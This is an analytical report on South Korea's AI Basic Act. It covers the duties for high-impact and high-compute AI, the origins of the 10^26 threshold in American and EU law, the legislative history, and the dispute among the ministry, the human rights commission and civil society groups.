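The operator can decide, according to the risk, whether people intervene constantly or only in exceptional cases, so human oversight does not require someone to watch the system around the clock. Existing staff can do the job if they have clear authority to step in. The ministry also lets small firms assign risk management to staff with other duties, though it recommends keeping those staff independent of the development team.

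### Relying on the developer's work

If an AI-using business operator has not made a major change to the system's functions, the decree treats it as having carried out any measures the developer took for risk management, explanation or user protection. This does not extend to human oversight or documentation.

Eichen reads the rule as only a partial exemption, because the operator must build the developer's measures into its own programme and add to them for its own setting. The decree's wording is more generous, and the ministry's operator guideline describes the rule as an exemption meant to avoid double regulation. The two readings may differ little in practice. A developer can hardly have managed risks that arise only in one operator's business, so the operator has no developer measures to rely on for those risks.

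The operator also needs proof and can ask the developer for the necessary documents, but the developer only has to make an effort to cooperate. Lee Geun-woo advises firms to secure a contractual right to the documents.

A firm that makes a major change becomes a developer itself and takes on the duties in both columns of the table. A change is major if the result is no longer recognisably the same AI, judging by its performance, safety, purpose and setting. The ministry counts building a general-purpose model into a high-impact system as a major change. Firms that use open-source models cannot easily examine the internal logic, so the ministry suggests that they record the model's name and version, check for known weaknesses, and test what comes out for a given input.

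Under Article 34(3), a firm that has taken equivalent measures under another law counts as having met the duties, in the cases listed in a schedule to the decree. The ministry provides a model "safety and trust document" for recording compliance, but firms may refer to their existing records instead of filling it in.

### Impact assessment

Article 35 requires operators only to "make efforts" to assess beforehand how a high-impact product or service may affect fundamental rights. A firm that tried but did not finish the assessment would therefore probably not be in breach.

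The Act offers an incentive for impact assessments instead. Government bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority consideration to products that have been assessed, according to the Act's text as reproduced in the ministry's impact assessment guideline. This could matter a good deal to a company that sells benefit-screening software to ministries, but a private lender that sells nothing to the state gains little.

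In an assessment, a firm identifies the people and groups the system affects and the constitutional rights involved, judges how widely and severely the system could affect them, and records how it will respond. Eichen reports that firms may reuse comparable work, such as a fundamental rights assessment under the EU's AI Act. The assessment partly overlaps with the compulsory duties, because the ministry's definition of risk under Article 34 includes harm to fundamental rights. A firm that skips the assessment must still look for such harm when it manages risk.

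### Three versions of a hiring tool

Suppose that an employer receives 1,000 applications for a job and buys an AI tool from a vendor to help with them.

In the simplest version, the tool corrects spelling in the applications before a recruiter reads them. Hiring is a listed area, but the tool has almost no influence on who gets the job. Lee Geun-woo gives a similar tool as an example of AI that only assists human judgement. The spelling tool is not high-impact, and the vendor only has to record why. If it runs on a language model, the disclosure duties for generative AI may still apply.

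Now suppose the tool scores and ranks the applicants. Lee Geun-woo argues that such a tool in effect decides who is rejected. On Eichen's account, it would generally not be high-impact if a recruiter with the authority to depart from the ranking examined the applications and made the choice. But if the recruiter reads only the top 50 applications, however carefully, the tool alone has rejected the other 950 applicants, and the employer could hardly say that their cases received substantive review.

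In the last version, a manager approves the ranking without reading any applications. This tool is high-impact despite the manager's signature. Lee Geun-woo warns that a system offering only an approval button creates a record that the review was a formality.

The software may be identical in the last two versions, with only the employer's conduct differing. The vendor must review the tool before supplying it, but cannot know how carefully each customer will read. It could forbid customers to rely on the ranking alone, but would have trouble checking that they comply. It is safer for the vendor to treat the tool as high-impact from the start.

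For the high-impact version, the vendor has the developer's duties. The employer's duties are less certain, because an AI-using business operator is one that offers products or services using AI, and an employer filling a vacancy is not obviously offering applicants a service. The operator guideline is inconsistent on this. In its sample document for a hiring system, the ministry calls the vendor's corporate customers AI-using business operators. Elsewhere, describing the real interview tool Viewinter HR, the ministry counts both applicants and the customers' recruiters as users, who have no duties. Lee Geun-woo assumes that a firm hiring with AI has duties, which seems the better reading if the high-impact track is to protect applicants. But an employer might still claim that recruitment is internal business and that it need not tell applicants about the AI.

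The ministry's sample document gives some idea of what compliance would involve. Its fictional vendor supplies a system that reads applications, analyses video interviews and decides who passes. The vendor trained the video and speech models on 20,000 recorded interviews, 65 per cent of them with men. Each month it compares results by sex, age and other characteristics, and it re-examines a group's results if the gap exceeds a set limit. If a result has a confidence score of 0.62, below the required 0.80, the system only issues a warning and displays the score.

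The sample has weaknesses that a firm would do well not to copy. The system makes the final hiring decision automatically, yet the accompanying user guide forbids customers to reject anyone on its output alone. Its risk scale is also too lenient. The vendor scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and adds them, with totals of 5 or 6 counting as "low risk". Large-scale structural discrimination scores 5 for severity. If it has never happened before, it scores 1 for likelihood:

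5 + 1 = 6, or "low risk".

A new system has no history, so its vendor could put the gravest risk in the document near the bottom of the list.

### Where the two tracks meet

The two tracks use different criteria, so a system can be on both, one or neither. In the table, systems on the compute track are assumed to meet the decree's conditions on technology and effects as well as the compute threshold.

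| Tracks | Case | Safety duties (Article 32) | High-impact duties (Article 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | A developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sells banks a service built on it that decides loan applications | The developer | The developer and each bank |
| Compute only | The same developer offers its model to the public as a general chatbot | The developer | Nobody |
| High-impact only | A small firm trains a credit-scoring model, and a bank refuses applicants on its scores without real review | Nobody | The small firm and the bank |
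| Neither | A firm sells car-parts makers a camera system that spots scratched parts | Nobody | Nobody |

The seller of the camera system has almost no duties beyond the advance review required by Article 33. Inspecting car parts does not appear to fall within any of the ten areas, but the ministry uses a similar system to show how to fill in parts of the safety and trust document.

The chatbot is generative AI, so its developer also has the disclosure duties. If another company puts the chatbot into its own app without substantially modifying it, that company has the disclosure duties for the app but none of the safety duties.

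The credit-scoring model shows how little compute a high-impact system may need. Say that it is a neural network with a million parameters, and that the firm trains it on ten million past loans, going through the data 100 times. The formula from the compute track gives a rough total, with each loan record taking the place of a token:

6 × 10^6 × 10^7 × 100 = 6 × 10^15 operations.

This is about one 17-billionth of the threshold. A single H100 chip, running at 40 per cent of its advertised speed, could do the work in about 15 seconds. The bank must still tell applicants in advance that it uses high-impact AI, and it shares the Article 34 duties with the firm that built the model.

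In the case that falls on both tracks, one developer trains the model and builds the lending service. Often, though, a start-up will build the service on a model it rents from a large laboratory. The laboratory then has the safety duties for the model. The start-up counts as the developer of the high-impact system because it built a general-purpose model into that system, and the banks that buy the service are AI-using business operators.

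It is less clear whether the start-up also takes on the safety duties. The guidelines count integration with high-impact AI as a substantial modification. But the draft safety notice shifts the duties only to a firm whose modification brings an AI into scope, and the laboratory's model was already in scope. The draft notice's approach is more workable, since the laboratory must assess the model's risks anyway.

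## What the design took from American and European law

In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025), an article on AI in Korean social security, Yang Seung-yeop distinguishes a European type of AI law that stresses basic rights from an American type centred on promoting industry. Yang finds both in the AI Basic Act, with more weight on industry. This description is fair, but there is little direct evidence of what the Korean drafters copied. The ministry has cited foreign laws in explaining the compute threshold and the exclusion of national security. For other provisions, the evidence of borrowing is mostly their resemblance to foreign law, which is sometimes close.

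### Where the figure of 10^26 came from

When the Ministry of Science and ICT released the draft decree in November 2025, it justified its threshold partly by citing overseas rules, "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard". The ministry did not name an American law in that sentence, and there are two obvious candidates.

The older source is Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law giving the president powers over industry, and required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of red-team tests. They did not need permission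 to train or release a model.

The order defined these models partly by what they could do, which is hard to know before training ends. Until the department set technical criteria, the duty therefore covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Owners also had to report computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second. The order's use of both total operations and operations per second may have contributed to the confusion between the two in English texts about the Korean Act.

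The order was still in force when the National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day before South Korea promulgated the Act. The ministry cited the American standard almost ten months after the revocation.

By then, the figure of 10^26 operations remained in American law chiefly through California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish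 a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, which used the same figure, but the governor did not sign it until December 2025.

An attachment to the ministry's release gives 10^26 as the threshold in California's frontier AI law and 10^25 as the one in the EU's AI Act, and the release never mentions the executive order. The American standard the ministry had in mind in November 2025 was therefore almost certainly California's.

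But California's law cannot be the whole explanation, because the ministry had already put 10^26 in the drafts it released on 17 September, 12 days before Newsom signed SB 53. Its officials may have been following the California bill, the revoked order or both, and the ministry has not said which. Either way, the figure probably goes back to the order. After the order made it well known, California legislators used it in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

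The ministry also did not explain why it preferred the American figure to the European one, which is ten times lower. "Overseas rules" could justify either figure. The closest the release comes to a reason is its description of the ministry's general approach, which was to put promotion before regulation and impose only the minimum necessary requirements. Bae Kyung-hoon, the minister who presented the draft, had taken a similar position at LG AI Research before joining the government. The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024) reports that he suggested a minimal set of standards.

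California's law, SB 53, may become stricter. OpenAI, which had opposed state-level AI rules, said in August 2026 that it would work with the state's legislature and governor to strengthen the law, according to the Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*.

### The European rule on compute

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other firms' products. Under Article 51, such a model carries "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

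The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting that test, or of learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include its size, its test results and the number of businesses that use it.

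Under South Korea's decree, a model is covered only if it reaches 10^26 operations and also meets conditions on technology and effects. In the EU, compute alone is enough to raise a presumption, but the Commission can also act on models below the threshold. California's rule is the simplest of the three, since the threshold alone determines whether a foundation model is a frontier model.

| Law | Compute threshold | Effect of exceeding it | Models below it |
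|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer had to report to the government | No reporting duty on the model |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | A foundation model counts as a frontier model | Never in scope |
| EU, Article 51 | 10^25 | The law presumes high-impact capabilities, and the developer can contest the result | The Commission can designate them |
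| South Korea, Article 32 and the decree | 10^26 | A system is in scope only if it also meets the other conditions | Never in scope |

The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, nine times the European threshold, so its developer would have to notify the Commission. In South Korea the developer would have no obligations under Article 32. If tests showed that the model was unusually good at helping people make weapons, the ministry still could not bring it into scope, while the Commission could designate even a model trained with a hundredth of the compute.

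The two laws also differ for models above both thresholds. Suppose a developer trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and newer models have since overtaken it. In the EU, the developer has to persuade the Commission that the model no longer belongs in the category. In South Korea, the developer can decide for itself that its technology is no longer the most advanced and file nothing, and the ministry would have to find out and disagree. This spares developers some paperwork but leaves the ministry without a reliable list of the large models on its market.

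The Korean conditions beyond compute look similar to those in EU law. The test of "most advanced" technology resembles the EU's comparison with the most advanced models. The condition on widespread effects on life, safety and fundamental rights resembles the EU's definition of systemic risk, which refers to a model's reach and to harm to health, safety and fundamental rights that can spread at scale. The ministry may have combined an American compute threshold with European conditions, but it has not said so. If it did, it also changed how the conditions work. The EU uses them to describe the kind of model its compute threshold is meant to identify, whereas South Korea uses them as additional tests that a model above the threshold can fail.

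The Korean and EU rules for counting compute are also similar. Under a recital in the EU Act's preamble, the total covers activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Korean draft notice lets developers leave out computation that did not substantially improve capabilities. The EU has largely settled whether compute used to generate synthetic data counts, but the Korean notice doesn't mention synthetic data, so the question remains open in South Korea.

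The fraction of one third also appears in both regimes. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Korean guidelines give retraining at least a third of the parameters as an example of a substantial modification. The ministry may have taken the fraction from the European guidelines, but it applied it to parameters instead of compute. Full fine-tuning on a billion tokens, as in the earlier example, would meet the Korean test but not the European one, because it would use only about 0.007 per cent of the original compute.

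### "High-impact" means different things in the two laws

The phrase "high-impact" appears in both the EU's law and South Korea's, but with different meanings. The EU uses "high-impact capabilities" in its rule on compute to describe how powerful a general-purpose model is. South Korea defines "high-impact AI" by its use, such as screening job applicants, regardless of training compute, so its European counterpart is the "high-risk AI system".

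### The two lists of sensitive uses

The EU's main list of high-risk uses is Annex III of its AI Act, which covers eight areas. Another part of the Act adds AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, or is itself such a product. The Korean list in Article 2(4) combines uses and products, so it has to be compared with both parts of the European law.

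| South Korea, Article 2(4) | Nearest EU rule | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Energy supply | Annex III: safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and heating | The EU covers only safety components |
| Drinking water | Annex III: safety components in water supply | The EU covers only safety components |
| Systems for providing and using health care | Annex III: eligibility for public health services, and triage of emergency patients | South Korea covers more of health care |
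| Medical devices | Rules on regulated products, outside Annex III | The EU ties high-risk status to independent checks under its device laws |
| Nuclear materials and facilities | No separate entry | Some uses may count as electricity supply in the EU |
| Biometric analysis for criminal investigations or arrests | Annex III: remote identification, sorting people by sensitive traits, and emotion recognition | The EU also covers uses outside policing |
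| Judgments with a significant effect on rights and obligations, such as hiring and lending | Annex III: employment, creditworthiness, and life and health insurance | The Korean wording is open-ended, while the EU lists specific uses |
| Vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems | Annex III: safety components in road traffic management; separate laws for vehicles | South Korea puts all of transport in one item |
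| Public decisions that affect people | Annex III: access to public benefits and services | The Korean item may reach other kinds of decision |
| Assessment of pupils up to secondary school | Annex III: admission, assessment and exam monitoring at all levels | The EU includes universities and vocational training |
| No separate entry | Annex III: other police uses, migration and asylum, courts, and elections | The Korean item on public decisions may cover some of these |

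Most of the areas the Korean Act lists have some European equivalent, but the wording is mostly Korean. The drafters probably took the idea of regulating AI by listing sensitive areas from Europe, then filled in the list from Korean law. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) calls the Act's approach risk-based, like the EU's, but notes that the Act does not adopt the EU's four levels of risk.

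A use that appears only on the European list may still carry duties in South Korea. An immigration office that used AI to assess asylum claims would be making a public decision that affects people, though it is arguable whether asylum seekers belong to "the public" in the Korean text. The gap is clearer for emotion recognition. A shop that used AI to read customers' moods from their faces would have a high-risk system in the EU, but the Korean item on biometrics covers only criminal investigations and arrests.

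Both laws also exclude some systems in the listed areas. South Korea's law includes only those with the potential for a significant effect. In the EU, an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. Both laws would probably exclude the spelling tool in the earlier hiring example.

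In the EU, a tool that ranks job applicants is always high-risk if it is an Annex III system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as their performance at work. This is true even if a recruiter carefully reads every application. Under the Korean guidelines, the same recruiter's review would generally keep the tool out of the high-impact category. Human review is therefore a duty for high-risk systems in the EU, while in South Korea it is also a way to avoid the category.

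### Duties, bans and fines

The EU places most duties on the "provider", the firm that develops a high-risk system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name. The provider must manage risks, check the training data, write technical documentation, design the system for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. A "deployer", which uses the system, has fewer duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs.

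South Korea gives AI developers and AI-using business operators the same five categories of duties. Early in 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that the Act barely distinguished between the two roles, but that the decree might. The decree narrowed the difference from the EU by allowing AI-using business operators to rely on many of the developer's measures. However, no Korean provision matches the EU's conformity assessment.

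An employer that buys a hiring tool is clearly a deployer under EU law, which defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The employer's position under the Korean Act is uncertain. The EU also requires deployers of many high-risk systems to tell people that the system is helping to make decisions about them, and gives those people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. The Korean Act requires notice only to users.

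The AI Basic Act has no equivalent of Article 5 of the EU's Act, which bans practices such as social scoring, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet, and inferring employees' emotions at work, with some exceptions. None of the official article headings published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute refers to prohibited AI, and Shin & Kim and the Future of Privacy Forum both note the absence of such an article. A Korean firm could therefore build such a face database without breaching the AI Basic Act, although the country's privacy law might prevent it.

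Korean legislators left out provisions on prohibited AI because industry feared excessive regulation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill*. The EU has meanwhile added a ban on AI that produces non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The ban starts on 2 December 2026, according to the ZDNet Korea article *EU AI법 집행 본격화* (이 and 남, 2026), and addresses the harm in the Grok case.

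The laws are furthest apart on fines:

- In South Korea, the maximum is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, regardless of the firm's size.
- In California, a large developer can owe up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53.
- In the EU, breaches of the high-risk duties can cost up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and breaches of the bans up to €35 million or 7 per cent.

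For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3 per cent is €300 million. For small firms in the EU, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

### Which duties applied first

The EU passed its law first, but South Korea was the first to apply general duties to AI in sensitive uses. Korean operators have had these duties since 22 January 2026. The EU's comparable high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but 이 and 남 report that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, education and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery.

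For compute, the EU's rules took effect first. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, five months before Article 32, and the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine their developers on 2 August 2026. With the Korean grace period still running, a developer above both thresholds already risks much larger penalties in Europe.

The delay gives South Korea fewer European examples to learn from, since no regulator in the EU has yet enforced the high-risk duties. But Kyoungjin Choi, the law professor, told 이 and 남 that the government might consult the EU's detailed criteria when it amends the Korean provisions on deepfakes and high-impact AI.

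### From "high-risk" to "high-impact"

The high-impact track is older than the Act. In February 2023, a subcommittee of the National Assembly approved a bill that combined several earlier proposals and placed duties on AI used in a "high-risk domain". The European Commission had published its proposal for the EU's law, including a list of high-risk uses, in April 2021. That law was still a proposal in February 2023, but the Korean drafters could have drawn on the published text.

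The human rights commission found the Korean version too weak and in 2023 called for changes that would bring it closer to the EU's text. The bill never reached a final vote and lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

The new Assembly started over with much the same text. The digital information committee of the lawyers' group Minbyun and three other civic groups (2024) compared the 11 bills pending on 31 October 2024 in *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서*. Nine used the term "high-risk area AI", and eight of those had similar lists of areas, with energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices and nuclear facilities near the top. The bill by Jeong Jeom-sig of the ruling party also contained the five duties now in Article 34 and the same proviso limiting explanations to what is technically possible.

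Much of the Act was thus already on the table that October. Comparing the groups' account with the final law shows what changed in the next two months:

| Feature | The 11 bills in October 2024 | The Act as passed in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the category | "High-risk area" AI in nine bills, "high-risk" AI in two | "High-impact" AI |
| Education | On none of the lists | Assessment of pupils up to secondary school |
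| Prohibited AI | One bill, by Kwon Chil-seung, which left the practices to a decree | None |
| Impact assessment | A duty to make efforts, in a bill by Lee Hun-gi | A duty to make efforts |
| Rights of the people concerned | Rights to an explanation and to object or refuse, in a bill by Hwang Hee | No such individual rights |
| Penalties for breaching the duties on sensitive uses | None | A fine for disobeying a corrective order |

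The groups objected to the phrase "high-risk area" because not every AI system in a risky area is itself risky. They preferred "high-risk AI", the EU's term. The Act partly meets their objection, since a system must have a potentially significant effect as well as a listed use to fall into the category, but its drafters chose a different term.

"High-impact" had entered the text by 21 November 2024, when a subcommittee approved the merged bill. The final text merged 19 bills, so the term could have come from one of the eight that the groups had not covered, or from the subcommittee itself. The drafters published no explanation for the change. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which never became law, had used "high-impact system" since 2022 for roughly the same idea, but again the resemblance is the only evidence of a link. The new term sounds less alarming than "high-risk",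 which may have appealed to industry.

Part of another definition probably came from the OECD. Most of the 11 bills defined AI as the electronic implementation of human abilities such as learning and reasoning. The civic groups considered this broad enough to include old-fashioned translation software, and urged the Assembly to adopt wording compatible with the OECD's definition, which the EU also uses. The Act keeps the earlier definition for "artificial intelligence" and adds one for "AI system" that refers, like the OECD's, to objectives, inference, autonomy and adaptability.

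In distinguishing developers from users of AI, the Assembly passed over a definition closer to the European one. Kim Woo-young's bill defined an "operator" as anyone who runs an AI system for their own work or to provide a service, which would have covered an employer using a hiring tool. The groups supported that definition, but the Act follows the bills by Ahn Cheol-soo, Kwon and Hwang, which cover a firm using AI only if it provides a product or service. That choice left it doubtful whether the Act covers such employers.

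The ministry's power to investigate seems to be a late addition. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports that Park Jun-tae, a member of the ruling party, complained on 17 December that the merged text contained investigation powers that had not been in the original. Kim Yong-min, of the opposition, also criticised the exclusion for defence and national security at that meeting, arguing that almost anything could be exempted if a decree set its scope. Kim asked whether it would cover the tracking of legislators' locations during that month's martial law crisis. Yoo Sang-im, the minister at the time, answered that separate laws could deal with defence. When the ministry later defined the exclusion by decree, it pointed out that the EU's law has one too.

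The origin of the compute clause is harder to trace. The groups found that two of the 11 bills imposed special duties on developers of powerful models. Jeong's bill included a duty to ensure the safety of generative AI. Kim Woo-young's required operators connected with "high-risk general-purpose foundation models" to report on their training data, safety evaluations and cybersecurity. Executive Order 14110 had similar reporting requirements for American developers. The groups' comparison does not show whether either bill used compute to decide which models were covered.

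The groups proposed a rule close to the one eventually adopted. They cited the EU's Act and the executive order in asking for a safety duty on general-purpose AI "above a certain standard", but they did not say that the standard should be an amount of computation.

The compute clause was in the text by the time the Assembly voted on 26 December. Four days later, Shin & Kim described it as a duty on "large-scale AI" above a certain size. The Asia Business Daily's reports on the two committee votes mention high-impact AI but not compute, and Choi, writing after promulgation, still described the Act as regulating mainly high-impact and generative AI. No published account identifies which of the 19 bills first contained the clause, or whether the committee wrote it when merging them.

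## What the ministry, the human rights commission and industry each argue

The dispute over the AI Basic Act is mostly about the duties in Articles 31 to 36 and how the ministry has filled in their details. None of the main parties is asking the National Assembly to repeal the law. Even BSA, the software trade group, told the ministry in October 2025 that passing it had been a very important step, before asking for a long list of changes.

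### The ministry: few rules, and time to correct them

The ministry argues that South Korea is behind in AI and must not fall further back. Bae Kyung-hoon, the minister, made this case in a social media post on 16 September 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”*. Bae argued that a leading country can choose to moderate its speed, but that slowing down is very different for a country that is still catching up and trying to create new markets. The minister also listed the unpredictable dangers of high-impact AI among the problems that needed serious thought. Bae wrote that South Korea should press the accelerator on research and industrial use, and have brakes that work. Bae stressed "speed responsibility" over speed control, and 박 takes the phrase to mean making AI safe and reliable enough to justify the pace.

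This is a fairly strong argument against a pause, because if South Korea alone slowed down, its people would still be exposed to the systems that American and Chinese firms kept building. It is a much weaker argument for any particular set of restrictions, since the human rights commission could accept everything Bae wrote and still want a lower compute threshold. The ministry's two roles could also conflict. Its plans include a national frontier model, and if training that model takes more than 10^26 operations, the ministry may have to enforce Article 32 against its own project.

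A ministry official promised in September 2025 to impose "only the minimum necessary regulations", after consulting more than 80 private-sector experts, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. To avoid duplication, the Ministry of Science and ICT also consulted the regulators of medicines, finance, nuclear safety and personal data, and agreed that firms meeting similar duties under certain other laws would not have to meet them twice. A maker of diagnostic software, for example, already has to comply with the Digital Medical Products Act, and a second set of documents would cost it money and probably do little for patients.

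The two tracks, training compute and area of use, fit the same approach. Nobody can list in advance every use of a very powerful model, so its developer has to look for dangers in the model itself. The danger of a loan-scoring program depends much more on how a bank uses it than on how powerful it is. A single scale of risk would either miss the loan-scoring program or burden every developer of a large model with rules meant for banks. The ministry has not set out this reasoning at length, but its criteria are consistent with it.

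Officials also see it as an advantage that the duties apply to so few firms. Two days before the Act took effect, they told reporters that no model in the world yet met the conditions for high-performance AI and that no service in South Korea counted as high-impact, Jie reports. They said self-driving vehicles that need no human driver in normal operation might count as high-impact later. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister for AI policy, said the ministry was working "from the most basic level of global consensus". On this view, it is better to have safety duties in place before the systems that need them arrive, with almost no burden on firms until then.

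The statement about high-impact AI was surprising, though. Jie's article describes the category as fully automated systems in critical sectors, which is narrower than the Act's definition. It is also hard to reconcile with the ministry's guideline for high-impact operators, which discusses an interview tool that Korean recruiters use.

Kim conceded the law had flaws. "It passed because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going," Kim told the reporters. This is the ministry's case for putting so much detail in the decree, notices and guidelines, which it can revise much faster than the Assembly can amend an Act. The November draft allowed the minister to add exceptions to the disclosure duties by notice as technology changed. The ministry also said it would use questions and complaints to its support desk when it revised the rules.

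The grace period makes sense if the ministry expects to correct its rules, because it would be unfair to fine firms for misreading the first version. For that period, the ministry promised expert advice and a budget to help firms pay for verification, certification and impact assessments. This help matters most to small firms, which are the least likely to have lawyers who can read several hundred pages of guidelines.

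### The human rights commission: too few people are protected

The National Human Rights Commission of Korea is an independent state body whose advice on draft laws does not bind the government. It took a position before the ministry published its first draft decree. On 1 September 2025 it announced that it had asked the Speaker of the National Assembly for "careful consideration" of a bill to suspend some of the firms' duties, according to MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025). Industry wanted the suspension, but the commission argued that the duties were needed.

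The commission issued its opinion on the draft decree on 21 December 2025. Eight days later, fifteen civil society groups, including trade unions, consumer bodies and digital rights organisations, summarised it in eight points in a joint statement, *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations* (2025). The table compares those points with what is known of the final decree.

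| What the commission asked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Specify the high-impact areas, and include uses that other countries ban, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools | Not adopted: the list still has the Act's ten areas |
| Add protections for affected persons, such as job applicants, patients and loan applicants | Not adopted as a duty: the ministry only recommends such protection, in a guideline |
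| Restrict the defence exclusion, and have the National AI Strategy Committee deliberate on what it covers | No known change |
| Lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations | Not adopted: the threshold is 10^26 |
| Make high-impact operators keep documents for ten years, and oblige developers to cooperate with them | Not adopted: the period is five years, and developers need only make an effort |
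| Have impact assessments check a system's intended purpose, repeat them before major changes, and let public bodies request the documents | No known change |
| Delete the exceptions to investigations that appear only in the decree | No known change |
| Include human rights experts on the Committee, and in impact assessments and the drafting of guidelines | No known change |

The ministry therefore rejected every request whose outcome is known. It probably rejected the rest too, since Yoo reported in December that it planned no major changes to the draft after the public comments. Bae had promised in November to "faithfully reflect various voices from the field", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*.

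The commission objected to the 10^26 threshold because no AI in South Korea had reached it, so the duty protected nobody. The ministry sees the same fact as a sign of restraint. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 might alone achieve less than the commission hoped, because a developer above it could still conclude that its model was not among the most advanced, or posed no widespread risk, and so fell outside Article 32.

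The commission asked the ministry to add to the list of high-impact areas, which the Act lets it do by decree. It asked only that emotion recognition systems carry the high-impact duties. A decree could hardly create a ban that the Act does not contain. Oh Byung-il, director of the campaign group Digital Justice Network, went further and criticised the Act itself for prohibiting nothing.

Oh was speaking to the newspaper Hankyung. *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (Sangeun Lee, 2025), the newspaper's report, gives an example of what the list leaves out. In August 2025 the steelmaker Hyundai Steel deployed robotic patrol dogs at its Dangjin plant, and critics called them tools for monitoring workers. Sangeun Lee writes that the dogs would probably not be high-impact AI, because the draft guidelines generally exclude surveillance that does not directly threaten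 life or physical safety. The Act's definition also covers significant effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, but only for systems used in one of the ten listed areas, and monitoring employees is not clearly in any of them.

Of the commission's concerns, civil society groups have developed the one for affected persons furthest. Chang Yeo-kyeong, director of the Institute for Digital Rights, a research group in Seoul, argues in Kim Seong-i's interview *'영향받는 자'의 권리* (2026) that the Act's biggest flaw is that it excuses the hospitals and companies that use AI on other people. On Chang's reading, a hospital that runs a cancer-detection tool is a mere user with no duties, and the patient is not even a user. Chang would give people rights over data, including the right to know that a developer has trained AI on their data and to opt out. Chang would also give them a right to an explanation,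 backed by documents that firms must keep and a regulator can inspect, and rights concerning the long-term effects of AI in each sector.

As far as the ministry has stated a position, it argues that protecting people who are not users goes beyond the meaning of the Act. That is a reasonable point about the limits of a decree, and if it is right, Chang's proposals would require amending the Act. But the Act defines "affected person", as ITIF's summary of its terms shows, so the drafters at least had such people in mind.

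The commission also objected to the defence exclusion. Under the draft, the heads of the intelligence service, the defence ministry and the national police could each exempt AI from the Act by designating it as solely for defence or national security. The commission thought this power too broad, and pointed out that military and security AI can threaten the right to life. Including the police adds to the concern, because biometric analysis for criminal investigations is one of the ten high-impact areas. The police chief could exempt a face recognition system from the high-impact rules by labelling it national security AI. The ministry has pointed out that the EU's law also excludes national security. That supports having an exclusion, but the commission's complaint was about who decides what it covers.

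The request for ten years of record-keeping also has a precedent in EU law, which requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for that long. A longer period would help people who discover harm late. Discrimination in hiring, for instance, may become apparent only after an employer has used the same tool through many rounds of recruitment.

The civil society groups make these requests because they believe the ministry listens mainly to industry. Some of their evidence is weak. They infer that an explanatory session on 24 December was for industry's benefit, but concede that nobody outside knows what the participants discussed. Chang offers better evidence in *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*, an interview that the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, published in 2026. Chang says that the National AI Strategy Committee has very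 few members who represent citizens or workers, that about 80 per cent of its members are men, and that the ministry in effect runs it. As an example of the result, Chang cites a government plan to put AI care robots in older people's homes. According to Chang, officials treated the plan as a way to expand the robotics industry, and the health and welfare ministry had little say in whether it would improve care.

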